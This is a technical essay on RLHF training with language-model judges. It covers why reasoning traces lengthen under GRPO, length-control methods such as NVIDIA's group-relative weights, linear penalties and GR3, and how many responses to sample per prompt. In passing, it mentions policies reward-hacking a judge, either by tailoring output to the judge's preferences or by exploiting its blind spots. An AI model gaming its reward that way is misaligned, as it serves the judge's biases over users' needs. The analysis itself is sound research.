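The model's reasoning grew longer during NVIDIA's RLHF run. *Nemotron 3 Nano* distinguishes this growth from reward hacking because the judge read only the final answer, and compares it to that of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to earn higher rewards by reasoning for longer.

Traces can grow even when the judge does not read them and so cannot be misled by them, because GRPO reinforces every token of a high-reward response, including its trace. They will grow whenever responses with long traces receive higher rewards on average. Better reasoning is one possible reason for this, but long traces may also tend to come with long answers, which a biased judge prefers. If answer length correlates with reward at 0.4 and with trace length at 0.5, trace length will correlate with reward at 0.2 even if the reasoning contributes nothing. A policy could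 also use its trace to work out what the judge likes rather than what the user needs, which would be ordinary reward hacking.

The optimizer can also contribute to longer responses. Some versions of GRPO average the loss over the tokens of each response. Training then lowers the probability of each token in a bad 10,000-token response only a tenth as much as in a bad 1,000-token response, so it discourages long failures less than short ones.

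NVIDIA's own account fits poorly with the comparison to DeepSeek-R1. *Nemotron 3 Nano* says that RLHF prompts usually need little reasoning, calls the additional thinking redundant, and reports that removing much of it did no harm. The removed reasoning was therefore probably not what had improved the answers.

In other training, longer outputs did accompany better work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes five training runs in which no judge read the reasoning. The trained models generated 1.23 to 2.07 times as many tokens per attempt as the original model, and their benchmark scores rose. Output length grew most for a coding model whose reward depended only on hidden tests, which don't reward length. These counts cover everything the models wrote, including code and tool calls, so they don't show how much the reasoning itself grew.

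More reasoning can also make answers worse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection tested Beam on factual questions at different levels of reasoning effort. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the questions it declined to answer at low effort. After training with a reward for declining when unsure, this share fell to 12%.

A developer can check which explanation applies by running the same checkpoint with full and reduced reasoning budgets, then having both people and the judge compare the final answers. If neither people nor the judge favours the full-budget answers, the added reasoning is redundant. If only the judge favours them, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

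### What each added token costs

Writing and training on an added token takes eight FLOPs per active parameter of the policy. If the token is in the final answer, the judge also reads it in each of the $m$ comparisons that include the response:

$$\text{trace: } 8P_{\text{policy}} \qquad\qquad \text{final answer: } 8P_{\text{policy}} + 2mP_{\text{judge}}$$

Nemotron 3 Super has 12 billion active parameters, and its judge has 22 billion. At these sizes, a trace token takes 96 billion FLOPs. A final-answer token takes 184 billion if the judge compares responses in a circle ($m = 2$) and 756 billion if it compares all pairs in a group of 16 ($m = 15$).

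Traces can still add more to the total because they are longer. In the worked example for that model, responses had traces of 4,000 tokens and final answers of 1,000. Doubling the traces would raise the FLOPs of a step with circular comparison by 57%, and doubling the final answers would raise them by 27%. The 27% would be higher if the judge also wrote more about longer answers.

In a synchronous step, the longest response matters more than the average because the other GPUs sit idle until it ends. In Beam's main reinforcement learning run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour. If those durations were independent, about 28% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one that took more than an hour. Removing only the longest responses can therefore save a lot of time without changing the typical response.

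### Group relative length control

NVIDIA's remedy for Nemotron 3 Nano compares each response's length with the lengths of the others in its group. It treats traces and final answers separately. With $\ell_i$ for the length of a trace, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ for the shortest and longest in the group, the weight of response $i$ is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j$$

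The shortest trace gets a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0. Subtracting the average makes the weights add up to zero, so the adjustment moves reward from long responses to short ones without changing the group's total. The same calculation gives a weight for each final answer, and the reward becomes

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{trace}} + 0.5\,\tilde{w}_i^{\text{answer}}$$

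where $R_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average of the judge's scores. The next table applies this to four responses with invented scores and lengths.

| Response | Base reward | Trace tokens | Answer tokens | Centred trace weight | Centred answer weight | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 10,000 | 1,200 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 4.000 |
| B | 4.0 | 4,000 | 800 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 4.125 |
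| C | 3.0 | 2,000 | 400 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 3.500 |
| D | 2.5 | 8,000 | 800 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 2.375 |

B overtakes A, which is slightly better but much longer. C rises from half a point below the group's mean to exactly the mean, so training no longer discourages it. The adjustment can change the difference between two responses' scores by at most one point, so a short response cannot overtake one that the judge scored more than a point higher.

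NVIDIA then adds a bonus for responses that are both short and good. The response with the shortest trace gains 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the response with the shortest final answer gains 0.5 on the same condition. In the example, C has the shortest trace and the shortest final answer, but its base reward is too low for either bonus. In a group of 16 without ties, about four responses reach the 80th percentile, so if length were unrelated to quality, the response with the shortest trace would get its bonus about a quarter of the time.

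Because the weights always run from 0 to 1, the adjustment does not reflect the absolute size of the differences in length. Traces of 2,000 to 2,010 tokens spread the rewards as widely as traces of 2,000 to 20,000. One extremely long response can also leave the others with nearly equal weights. With traces of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 42,000 tokens, the first three get weights of 1, 0.975 and 0.95 before centring, and the difference between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens changes the reward by only 0.025.

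*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy, but does not state whether this figure refers to traces, final answers or both. NVIDIA was therefore able to stop the growth, but without a comparison to a run that lacked length control, it is unclear how much the finished model's quality depends on that control.

### Hard limits and penalties near the limit

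The simplest control is a maximum length. In the RLHF stage for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA limited sequences to 49,152 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a response that long takes about 16 minutes, so the limit caps the time spent waiting for the slowest response. But it barely constrains a typical response of a few thousand tokens, which could double or triple in length and stay far below the limit.

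The developer also has to decide how to treat responses that reach the limit. Overlong filtering leaves these cut-off responses out of the loss, so the policy learns nothing from them. Without filtering, they count like any others. If a response reaches the limit during its trace, the judge has no final answer to read and will presumably give it a very low score, which teaches the policy to finish in time.

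NVIDIA used overlong filtering when training Nemotron 3 Nano with automatically checkable rewards, where it improved results on benchmarks that need much reasoning. It turned the filter off for Nemotron 3 Super's RLHF stage without giving a reason, but the difference makes sense. A cut-off mathematics solution may contain sound reasoning that needed more space, and penalizing it would discourage good work. A request for advice rarely needs a 49,000-token answer, so penalizing a response for reaching the limit is less likely to be a mistake.

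In circular comparison, a response that is cut off before its final answer is a very weak opponent, so it can raise the rewards of its two neighbours even if the software filters it out of the loss. Excluding the response before the comparisons begin would avoid this, but the comparisons could not start until it was clear which responses had failed to finish.

A gradual penalty lowers the reward before a response reaches the length limit. In DAPO's version, as Li and colleagues summarize it, the penalty is zero until the response enters a buffer before the limit, then grows linearly to 1 at the limit. With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, a response of 18,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.5.

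The run on complex written instructions in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* applied such a penalty only to responses that exceeded 32,768 tokens and scored at or below their group's average. The penalty rose over the next 16,384 tokens to a maximum of 0.25, so a penalized response of 40,960 tokens lost 0.125. Late in the run, the developers added a small term based on a response's length relative to its group, which suggests that they also wanted to influence responses below the token threshold.

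### Beam's linear penalty

Reflection reduced Beam's preference reward in proportion to the length of the final answer and penalized reasoning effort separately. Separate penalties are useful because they serve different purposes. The answer penalty is meant to cancel the judge's bias toward longer answers, so its ideal size depends on how strong that bias is. The reasoning penalty reflects how much compute a developer is willing to use for a better answer.

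The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how effort worked in the main reinforcement learning run but gives no coefficients. With each task, the policy received an effort setting that determined how many tokens it could use. If it used them all, the software ended the rollout and gave no reward for correctness. A linear length penalty also favoured the shorter of two equally correct responses. Median response length varied by at most a third within each phase, and by less than 5% in the later phases. This is consistent with the penalty preventing growth, although Reflection reports no run without the penalty.

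A linear penalty looks absolute, but GRPO makes most of it relative. If each token costs $\lambda$, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves

$$-\lambda\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length. A prompt that needs long answers is therefore not at a disadvantage compared with a prompt that needs short ones. The pressure within its group is stronger, however, because long answers usually differ by more tokens. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.0001. In a group with answers of 400 to 600 tokens, the longest loses 0.02 relative to the shortest. With answers of 4,000 to 6,000 tokens it loses 0.2, which is almost one of the five levels in Beam's preference reward. NVIDIA's formula would treat both groups alike.

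### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues object to any rule that adds a length term to the reward. A policy can then earn reward by being brief, whether or not its answer is good. In their experiments, additive terms of every strength they tried made responses shorter quickly and lowered the task reward. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

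$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

With their chosen $\alpha$ of 0.33, a response keeps 75% of its reward at average length, 86% at half the average, and 60% at twice the average. A response with a reward of 0 gains nothing from being short.

The next table applies both methods to the four responses above. For GR3, the base rewards are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, and length includes both the trace and the answer.

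| Response | Advantage without length control | With NVIDIA's method | With GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best, longest) | +1.26 | +0.72 | +0.71 |
| B (good, short) | +0.63 | +0.91 | +1.02 |
| C (mediocre, shortest) | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| D (worst, long) | −1.26 | −1.63 | −1.56 |

The two methods agree on A, B and D but differ on C. GR3 still discourages C because a short response with a modest reward gains less from a multiplier.

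This advantage depends on the reward scale having a meaningful zero. If the judge's scores ran from 1 to 5 without rescaling, even the worst response would gain from being short. If rewards were negative, the factor would favor long, bad responses by moving their rewards closer to zero. Pairwise rewards often have an arbitrary zero, so a developer who uses GR3 with a judge must first choose one. Li and colleagues compared each response's score with that of a reference response and used a formula like Bradley-Terry's to convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

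They chose $\alpha$ in a short calibration phase at the start of training. A response with the highest reward in its group and average length should not end up with a negative advantage, which requires

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{R}_j$$

They took the largest $\alpha$ that met this condition in nearly all groups. With $\alpha$ at 1, responses became much shorter but the policy improved little over its starting point.

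For RLHF, they trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from LMArena.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before RLHF | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| 4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| 4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| 8B, before RLHF | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| 8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| 8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

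GR3 matched or beat ordinary GRPO in all four comparisons with answers about half as long. Length rose at first under GR3 and fell once the reward levelled off, whereas it rose throughout under ordinary GRPO. This is good evidence that much of the added length was unnecessary. But the models wrote no reasoning traces and a scalar model scored their answers, so the experiment does not test the kind of growth NVIDIA saw.

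The case against additive rules is also relevant to NVIDIA's method. Li and colleagues tried the rule from Kimi k1.5, which, like NVIDIA's, scores each response by where its length falls between the shortest and longest in its group, then adds that score to the reward. Training collapsed, even though the rule gives wrong answers no bonus for being short. NVIDIA evidently avoided a collapse. However, Li and colleagues used rewards of 0 or 1 for mathematics, and a length term is larger relative to such rewards than half a point is relative to a judge's five-point scale.

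### Do length penalties punish hard prompts?

Some problems need long reasoning, and a rule that favours short responses may train a policy to stop too early. Li and colleagues tested this on a small reasoning model. The problems in MATH500 are mostly easier than those in AIME 2024.

| Length control | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
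| Limit of 4K tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8K tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Earlier group-relative rule, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Earlier group-relative rule, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed limits hardly affected scores on the easier problems but lowered scores on the hard ones by six to nine points. Group-relative rules avoided that loss because they compared each response only with other responses to the same problem.

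The earlier group-relative rule then failed on the easier problems instead. It penalizes length only in correct responses, but when all responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the penalty equally strong whatever its weight, which may be why even a weight of 0.01 did so much damage. NVIDIA's method has the same weakness if the judge gives every response in a group the same score and the recipe divides by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues left out groups in which every response had the maximum reward.

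Comparing responses within a group also doesn't protect the best answer to a hard prompt from a length penalty if that answer is the longest. Response A lost its lead this way in the worked example. A length penalty can therefore slow learning on the prompts where careful reasoning matters most.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge code, restricts when its length penalty applies. A response loses reward only if it scores at least 0.9 and is long compared with the best responses in its group, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. The last condition protects rare successes on difficult problems. In a comparison run where the penalty was always active, median length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, but the success rate also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. Another rule, ALP, adjusts the strength of the penalty to the policy's accuracy on each prompt.

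Both ideas need a measure of how well the policy is doing on a prompt. A correctness check provides one, as does a judge that compares responses with a fixed reference. Rewards based only on wins within the group do not, because they average one half on every prompt. Helpfulness scores provide only a rough measure, since a low average may mean either that the prompt is hard or that the judge is strict.

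How much reasoning is worth keeping also varies by task. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy in mathematics and coding often rises with length up to a peak, then levels off or declines. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that most length-control methods also train with a much shorter context window than the original model had, for example 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000 to 24,000. The shorter window alone could shorten the reasoning, so it can be hard to tell how much the method itself contributed.

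Beam's effort setting lets the policy respond at different lengths. Its final checkpoint solved 41% of the tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE at an effort of 512, and its score was still rising with effort, so a length penalty during training had not removed its ability to benefit from long reasoning. There is much less comparable evidence for ordinary conversation, where a judge supplies most of the reward. NVIDIA's 30% reduction suggests that long traces are often unnecessary there, but it is an average, and responses to a few difficult requests could have become worse without changing it much.

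## How many responses to sample per prompt

A larger group gives GRPO a better estimate of how well the policy usually does on a prompt, because it averages over more responses. But if the number of responses per step stays the same, larger groups mean fewer prompts per step, and a judge that compares all pairs within a group needs more calls.

### What a larger group adds

If the rewards for one prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $N$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/N$. With a standard deviation of one point, the average of four rewards is typically off by about 0.5 and the average of 16 by about 0.25.

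The improvement in the advantages is smaller. GRPO's average includes the response itself, and a little algebra shows that

$$r_i - \mu = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\big(r_i - \text{average of the other } N-1\big)$$

In the first worked example, response A had a reward of 4.5 and the other three averaged 3.17, a lead of 1.33. Response A's difference from the group mean was 1.0, three quarters of that lead. The constant factor hardly matters, so each response is in effect compared with the average of the others. Its lead over that average has a variance of $\sigma^2 N/(N-1)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for a group of 2, $1.33\sigma^2$ for 4, $1.14\sigma^2$ for 8 and $1.07\sigma^2$ for 16. Even a perfect baseline would leave a variance of $\sigma^2$, because the responses themselves differ. Most of the benefit of a larger group therefore comes from the first few responses.

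With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all the responses pass or all fail. Sampling more responses makes this less likely. If each of the $N$ responses passes independently with probability $p$, it happens with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$.

| Group size | Uniform groups at a 50% pass rate | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 4 | 13% | 66% | 96% |
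| 8 | 1% | 43% | 92% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 19% | 85% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 53% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates from published rollout statistics that in 44% of groups of 8, every response gets the same reward. Small groups also weaken the average update. A prompt with a 50% pass rate needs about 10 responses to reach about 95% of the update strength that a very large group would give, and a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs about 70.

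These percentages overstate the advantage of large groups, because a developer who samples fewer responses per prompt can use more prompts. At a 10% pass rate, 2,048 responses in groups of 16 yield about 104 groups with a signal. In groups of 4, they yield about 176, so the policy learns from more prompts even though more responses are wasted.

### Why a judge's scores change the calculation

Graded rewards are seldom equal across a whole group. Under NVIDIA's rule for Nemotron 3 Nano, the tie-break always separates the two responses in a comparison, so a group can be uniform only if gains and losses cancel. This would happen if each response were compared with the next in a circle, and the judge gave every response a 4 but always called the first of each pair slightly better. Each response would then get 4.5 once and 3.5 once. Avoiding uniform groups is therefore hardly a reason to use large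 groups with such a judge.

Avoiding groups with identical scores is still a reason to sample more responses per prompt when the judge uses a coarse scale and most responses get the top score. Suppose the policy now usually beats the fixed reference responses it is compared with, and 80% of its responses get the highest of five levels. Every response would get the top score in about 41% of groups of 4, compared with 17% of groups of 8 and 3% of groups of 16.

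Having few uniform groups also has a drawback. A uniform group only wastes compute, but when a judge scores equally good responses slightly differently, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference.

The problem is worst in groups of two. Rewards of 4.5 and 2.5 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 3.60 and 3.55. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives formally that only the order of the rewards matters in groups of two. A judge that ranks 20% of pairs wrongly then pushes the policy in the wrong direction, at full strength, on 20% of prompts. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the push would at least be smaller when the scores are close.

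Larger groups let a rare success stand out. When one response in a group passes and the rest fail, its advantage is $\sqrt{N-1}$, or 1.7 in a group of 4 and 3.9 in a group of 16. The same is true of a judge's averaged scores if one response gets a 5 and all the others get a 3. If the one high score is a mistake, however, the mistake gets the same large advantage. Rewards based on the share of comparisons won behave differently. With consistent verdicts, the best response gets

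$$\sqrt{\frac{3(N-1)}{N+1}}$$

which is 1.34 for a group of 4, 1.63 for a group of 16, and never more than 1.73. A developer who uses such rewards gains little emphasis on exceptional responses by enlarging the group.

### Prompts or responses: dividing 2,048 rollouts

Suppose a developer has enough compute to sample 2,048 responses per step. The number of judge calls depends on how many responses the developer samples per prompt and which pairs the judge compares. The last column uses the lengths and model sizes from the worked example for Nemotron 3 Super and leaves out the reference model.

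| Prompts × responses | Calls, circular or fixed reference | Calls, all pairs | Judge's share of FLOPs, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 16 | 2,048 | 15,360 | 76% |
| 256 × 8 | 2,048 | 7,168 | 59% |
| 512 × 4 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 38% |

Comparing responses in a circle or against a fixed reference takes the same number of judge calls per response at any group size, while comparing all pairs in a group of $N$ takes $(N-1)/2$ calls per response. Whether large groups are practical therefore depends on the comparison scheme. In the example, the FLOPs for one all-pairs step with groups of 16 would be enough for 2.5 times as many responses in groups of 4.

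The additional calls make each reward more accurate. An all-pairs reward averages 15 scores in a group of 16 but only three in a group of 4. Whether that matters depends on the judge's random error. If quality varies by one point within a group and a single score is typically off by 0.5, the error variance of a reward is 0.017 with 15 scores and 0.083 with three. Both are small compared with the quality variance of 1. If a single score is typically off by two points, the error variances are 0.27 and 1.33, so in the small group the error variance exceeds the quality variance. With a reasonably reliable judge, large all-pairs groups therefore use most of their calls for precision that makes little difference. In a circle, each response gets two scores regardless of group size.

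Using more prompts has a statistical benefit of its own. Different prompts push the policy in different directions, and a batch of 128 is a less representative sample than a batch of 512. Let $V_p$ be the variance of these directions between prompts and $V_r$ the variance between responses to the same prompt, which includes the judge's errors. Without division by the standard deviation, the noise in an update from $B$ responses is roughly

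$$\frac{1}{B}\left(N V_p + \frac{N}{N-1} V_r\right)$$

The first term favours small groups and the second favours large ones. The best size is $1 + \sqrt{V_r/V_p}$, which is 11 if responses vary 100 times as much as prompts do. Noise changes little near this size. Groups of 8 and 16 are almost equally noisy, groups of 4 and 32 are 10 to 12% noisier, and groups of 2 are 65% noisier. The ratio of 100 is invented, but a developer could estimate the real one by comparing the gradients from individual responses.

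Each prompt also needs preparation, either a checked reference answer in a scheme like Reflection's or its own set of criteria in one like the tournament experiments. Using 512 prompts per step instead of 128 quadruples this preparation for the same number of steps and uses up the data faster. The 30 RLHF steps of Nemotron-Cascade 2 used about 3,840 prompts, and at 512 per step they would have used 15,360.

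Small groups, on the other hand, finish sooner. At the rate of very long rollouts in Beam's main run, 8% of groups of 4 would contain a rollout that takes more than an hour, compared with 28% of groups of 16. This helps only an asynchronous system, since a synchronous one waits for the slowest of all 2,048 responses regardless of group size.

### Published group sizes

NVIDIA's published recipes with language-model judges all use the same numbers.

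| Training stage | Prompts per step | Group size | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, RLHF | 128 | 16 | Compares pairs in a circle |
| Nemotron 3 Super, RLHF (NVIDIA's documentation) | 128 | 16 | Compares pairs |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, RLHF | 128 | 16 | Compares all pairs |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, questions on long documents | 128 | 16 | Evaluates answers |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, code repair | 128 | 16 | Evaluates repairs |

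Academic experiments tend to use smaller groups. Yang and colleagues sampled eight reports per prompt for their tournaments, the timing comparison in *RRC* also used eight responses, and the experiment on Thai law used ten.

NVIDIA seems to use the same numbers by default rather than choosing them for judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also uses 128 × 16 for automatically checkable rewards, as does the stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 that trains the model to follow checkable instructions. The team departed from this default when it had a task-specific reason. For software engineering tasks with up to 200 turns, it used 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each. For competitive programming, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* says the team raised the group size to 16 to catch rare successes on extremely difficult problems. That reason applies less to ordinary conversation, where a judge can rank any set of answers.

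The same model's distillation stage tested the opposite extreme, a single response per prompt. In this stage, the policy learns from the probabilities that an earlier checkpoint assigns to each token, so the advantage does not depend on a group average. NVIDIA first used 128 prompts with 4 responses each, then found that 512 prompts with one response each were slightly more stable and gave similar final results. When the baseline does not come from the group, additional prompts appear to be at least as useful as additional responses.

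### Experiments that vary the group size

The main experiments on group size use mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt, changing the number of prompts to keep the total batch the same. The curves fitted to each run's accuracy as compute increased were essentially the same, which agrees with the flat optimum in the calculation above. The paper cautions that differences may appear with batches of 2,000 or more.

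Total batch size mattered more than the number of responses per prompt. Runs with small batches improved faster at first but ended at a lower level, and their results on separate benchmarks stopped improving early. A developer who wants to sample fewer responses per prompt should therefore add prompts to keep the total batch size the same.

*IsoCompute Playbook* tests 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem and 32 to 1,024 problems per batch, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. It measures compute as problems per batch times rollouts per problem times training steps. With 32 problems per batch, using few rollouts per problem gave the fastest early gains, but these levelled off, and using more rollouts gave better results as the compute budget grew. On problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget until it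 reached 512, then stopped rising.

On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most 6% of the time, the best group size levelled off earlier. The policy never solved many of these problems, however many responses it sampled, so with limited compute it was better to update the policy more often on the problems it could sometimes solve.

With a batch of 8,192 rollouts, the best split between problems and rollouts per problem depended on the length of training. On the easier set, short runs did better with more problems and long runs with more rollouts per problem. Changing the number of rollouts per problem moved the validation reward by up to 9.2%, while changing the number of problems moved it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the two effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

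The researchers attribute the advantage of large groups to interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the policy worse at another. At equal compute, larger groups led to more even progress across problems. Part of the effect depends on repeating the same problems many times. When the training set contained 500 problems instead of 6,000, groups of 512 overfitted and the best size was 256.

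These results are compatible with the finding that groups of 8 to 32 responses perform alike, because that comparison covered a narrow range. *IsoCompute Playbook* found its largest gains with groups several times larger and at high compute budgets.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue for sampling two responses per prompt, the smallest possible group. They say that GRPO works by contrasting good responses with bad ones, and that larger groups only reduce the noise in that contrast, which a batch with many pairs can average out just as well. They trained small models with groups of 2 and groups of 16 on the same sets of problems, so the runs with pairs used an eighth of the rollouts. The scores below are averages of the accuracies they report on five mathematics benchmarks.

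| Model and training set | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

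According to the abstract, groups of 2 responses retain 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 in 21% of the time. That percentage includes what the models could do before training. Groups of 2 achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, and only 85% for DS-1.5B. This is still a very good result for an eighth of the rollouts.

As a policy improves, more of its response pairs contain two correct answers and so provide no training signal. When Wu and colleagues replaced such pairs with newly sampled ones in a longer run, training with groups of 2 responses overtook training with groups of 16 and took less time.

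*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns on web search tasks. Accuracy rose from 24.8% with one rollout per prompt to 32.4% with 4, 34.2% with 8 and 34.9% with 16. All runs had the same number of steps, so the last 0.7 points required twice as many rollouts. But this method uses each prompt's group of rollouts to sort positions in the text into positive and negative examples, not to average rewards, so it is only loosely comparable to GRPO.

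### What carries over to judges

The statistics of the baseline apply to any reward, so the finding that moderate group sizes perform alike probably carries over to generative judges. The case for very large groups carries over less well, because it rests partly on finding rare correct answers and because *IsoCompute Playbook* treats every rollout as using the same compute. That assumption still holds when the judge compares responses in a circle or against a fixed reference, but comparing all pairs in a group of 512 would take 130,816 judge calls per prompt.

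With two responses per prompt, one call compares the whole group, so 2,048 responses need only 1,024 calls, half as many as a circle needs with larger groups. In the worked example, this would reduce the judge's share of the FLOPs to 17%. The creative-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also used two responses per prompt, but did not compare this group size with larger ones.

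The risk is that a judge often ranks two answers in the wrong order, which a correctness check seldom does. Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* does the same with generative verifiers. Judging each pair in both orders would bring the total back to 2,048 calls and remove most of the position bias. A developer could then skip pairs for which the two verdicts disagree.

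### Sampling more responses than the policy trains on

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) describes down-sampling, in which the policy generates many responses per prompt but trains on only some of them. One simple rule is to keep the responses with the highest and lowest rewards, because those in the middle have advantages near zero.

The saving depends on when the developer discards the rest. The next table applies the worked example to 128 prompts per step, with circular comparison. The figures are in units of 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the totals are sums of unrounded values.

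| Responses per prompt | Sampling | Judging | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 16, keep all | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| Sample 32, keep all | 4.9 | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.8 |
| Sample 32, discard 16 after judging | 4.9 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 20.4 |
| Sample 32, discard 16 before judging | 4.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 16.3 |

Discarding responses after judging them saves only training compute. Training uses the most FLOPs, but it performs them much faster than generation does, so the saving is smaller in time than in FLOPs. Discarding at this stage helps most when training GPUs are the bottleneck. It makes little sense when the judge compares all pairs, because with 32 responses per prompt that would take 63,488 calls, or 126 units, before any could be discarded.

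Discarding responses before judging also saves judge calls, but the developer has to choose which to keep without knowing their rewards. Removing cut-off responses and near-duplicates is safe enough. Keeping the first 16 responses to finish would also avoid waiting for the slowest, though it would favour short ones. A scalar reward model could make a first selection with very little compute, but it would add its own biases to the judge's.

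Selecting responses by reward is riskier with a judge than with a correctness check. Responses that exploit a blind spot in the judge get unusually high rewards, so a rule that keeps the responses with the highest and lowest rewards will keep them more often than others.

Developers can also discard whole prompts. In the code repair stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA excluded a prompt from the loss if its judge gave none of the 16 repairs a score above 0.5, because such prompts made training less stable. This saved no sampling or judging, since the repairs had already been generated and scored. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a filter that drops a problem from later passes through the data once the policy solves it at least 90% of the time, which saves sampling, judging and training. Final accuracy was also higher with this filter.

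*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues for varying the group size by prompt. Sampling eight rollouts for every question gives an easy question more than it needs and may still produce no correct answer to a hard one.

A developer using a judge could drop a prompt, or sample fewer responses to it, once nearly every response beats a fixed reference. Win rates from comparing the responses with each other would not identify such prompts.
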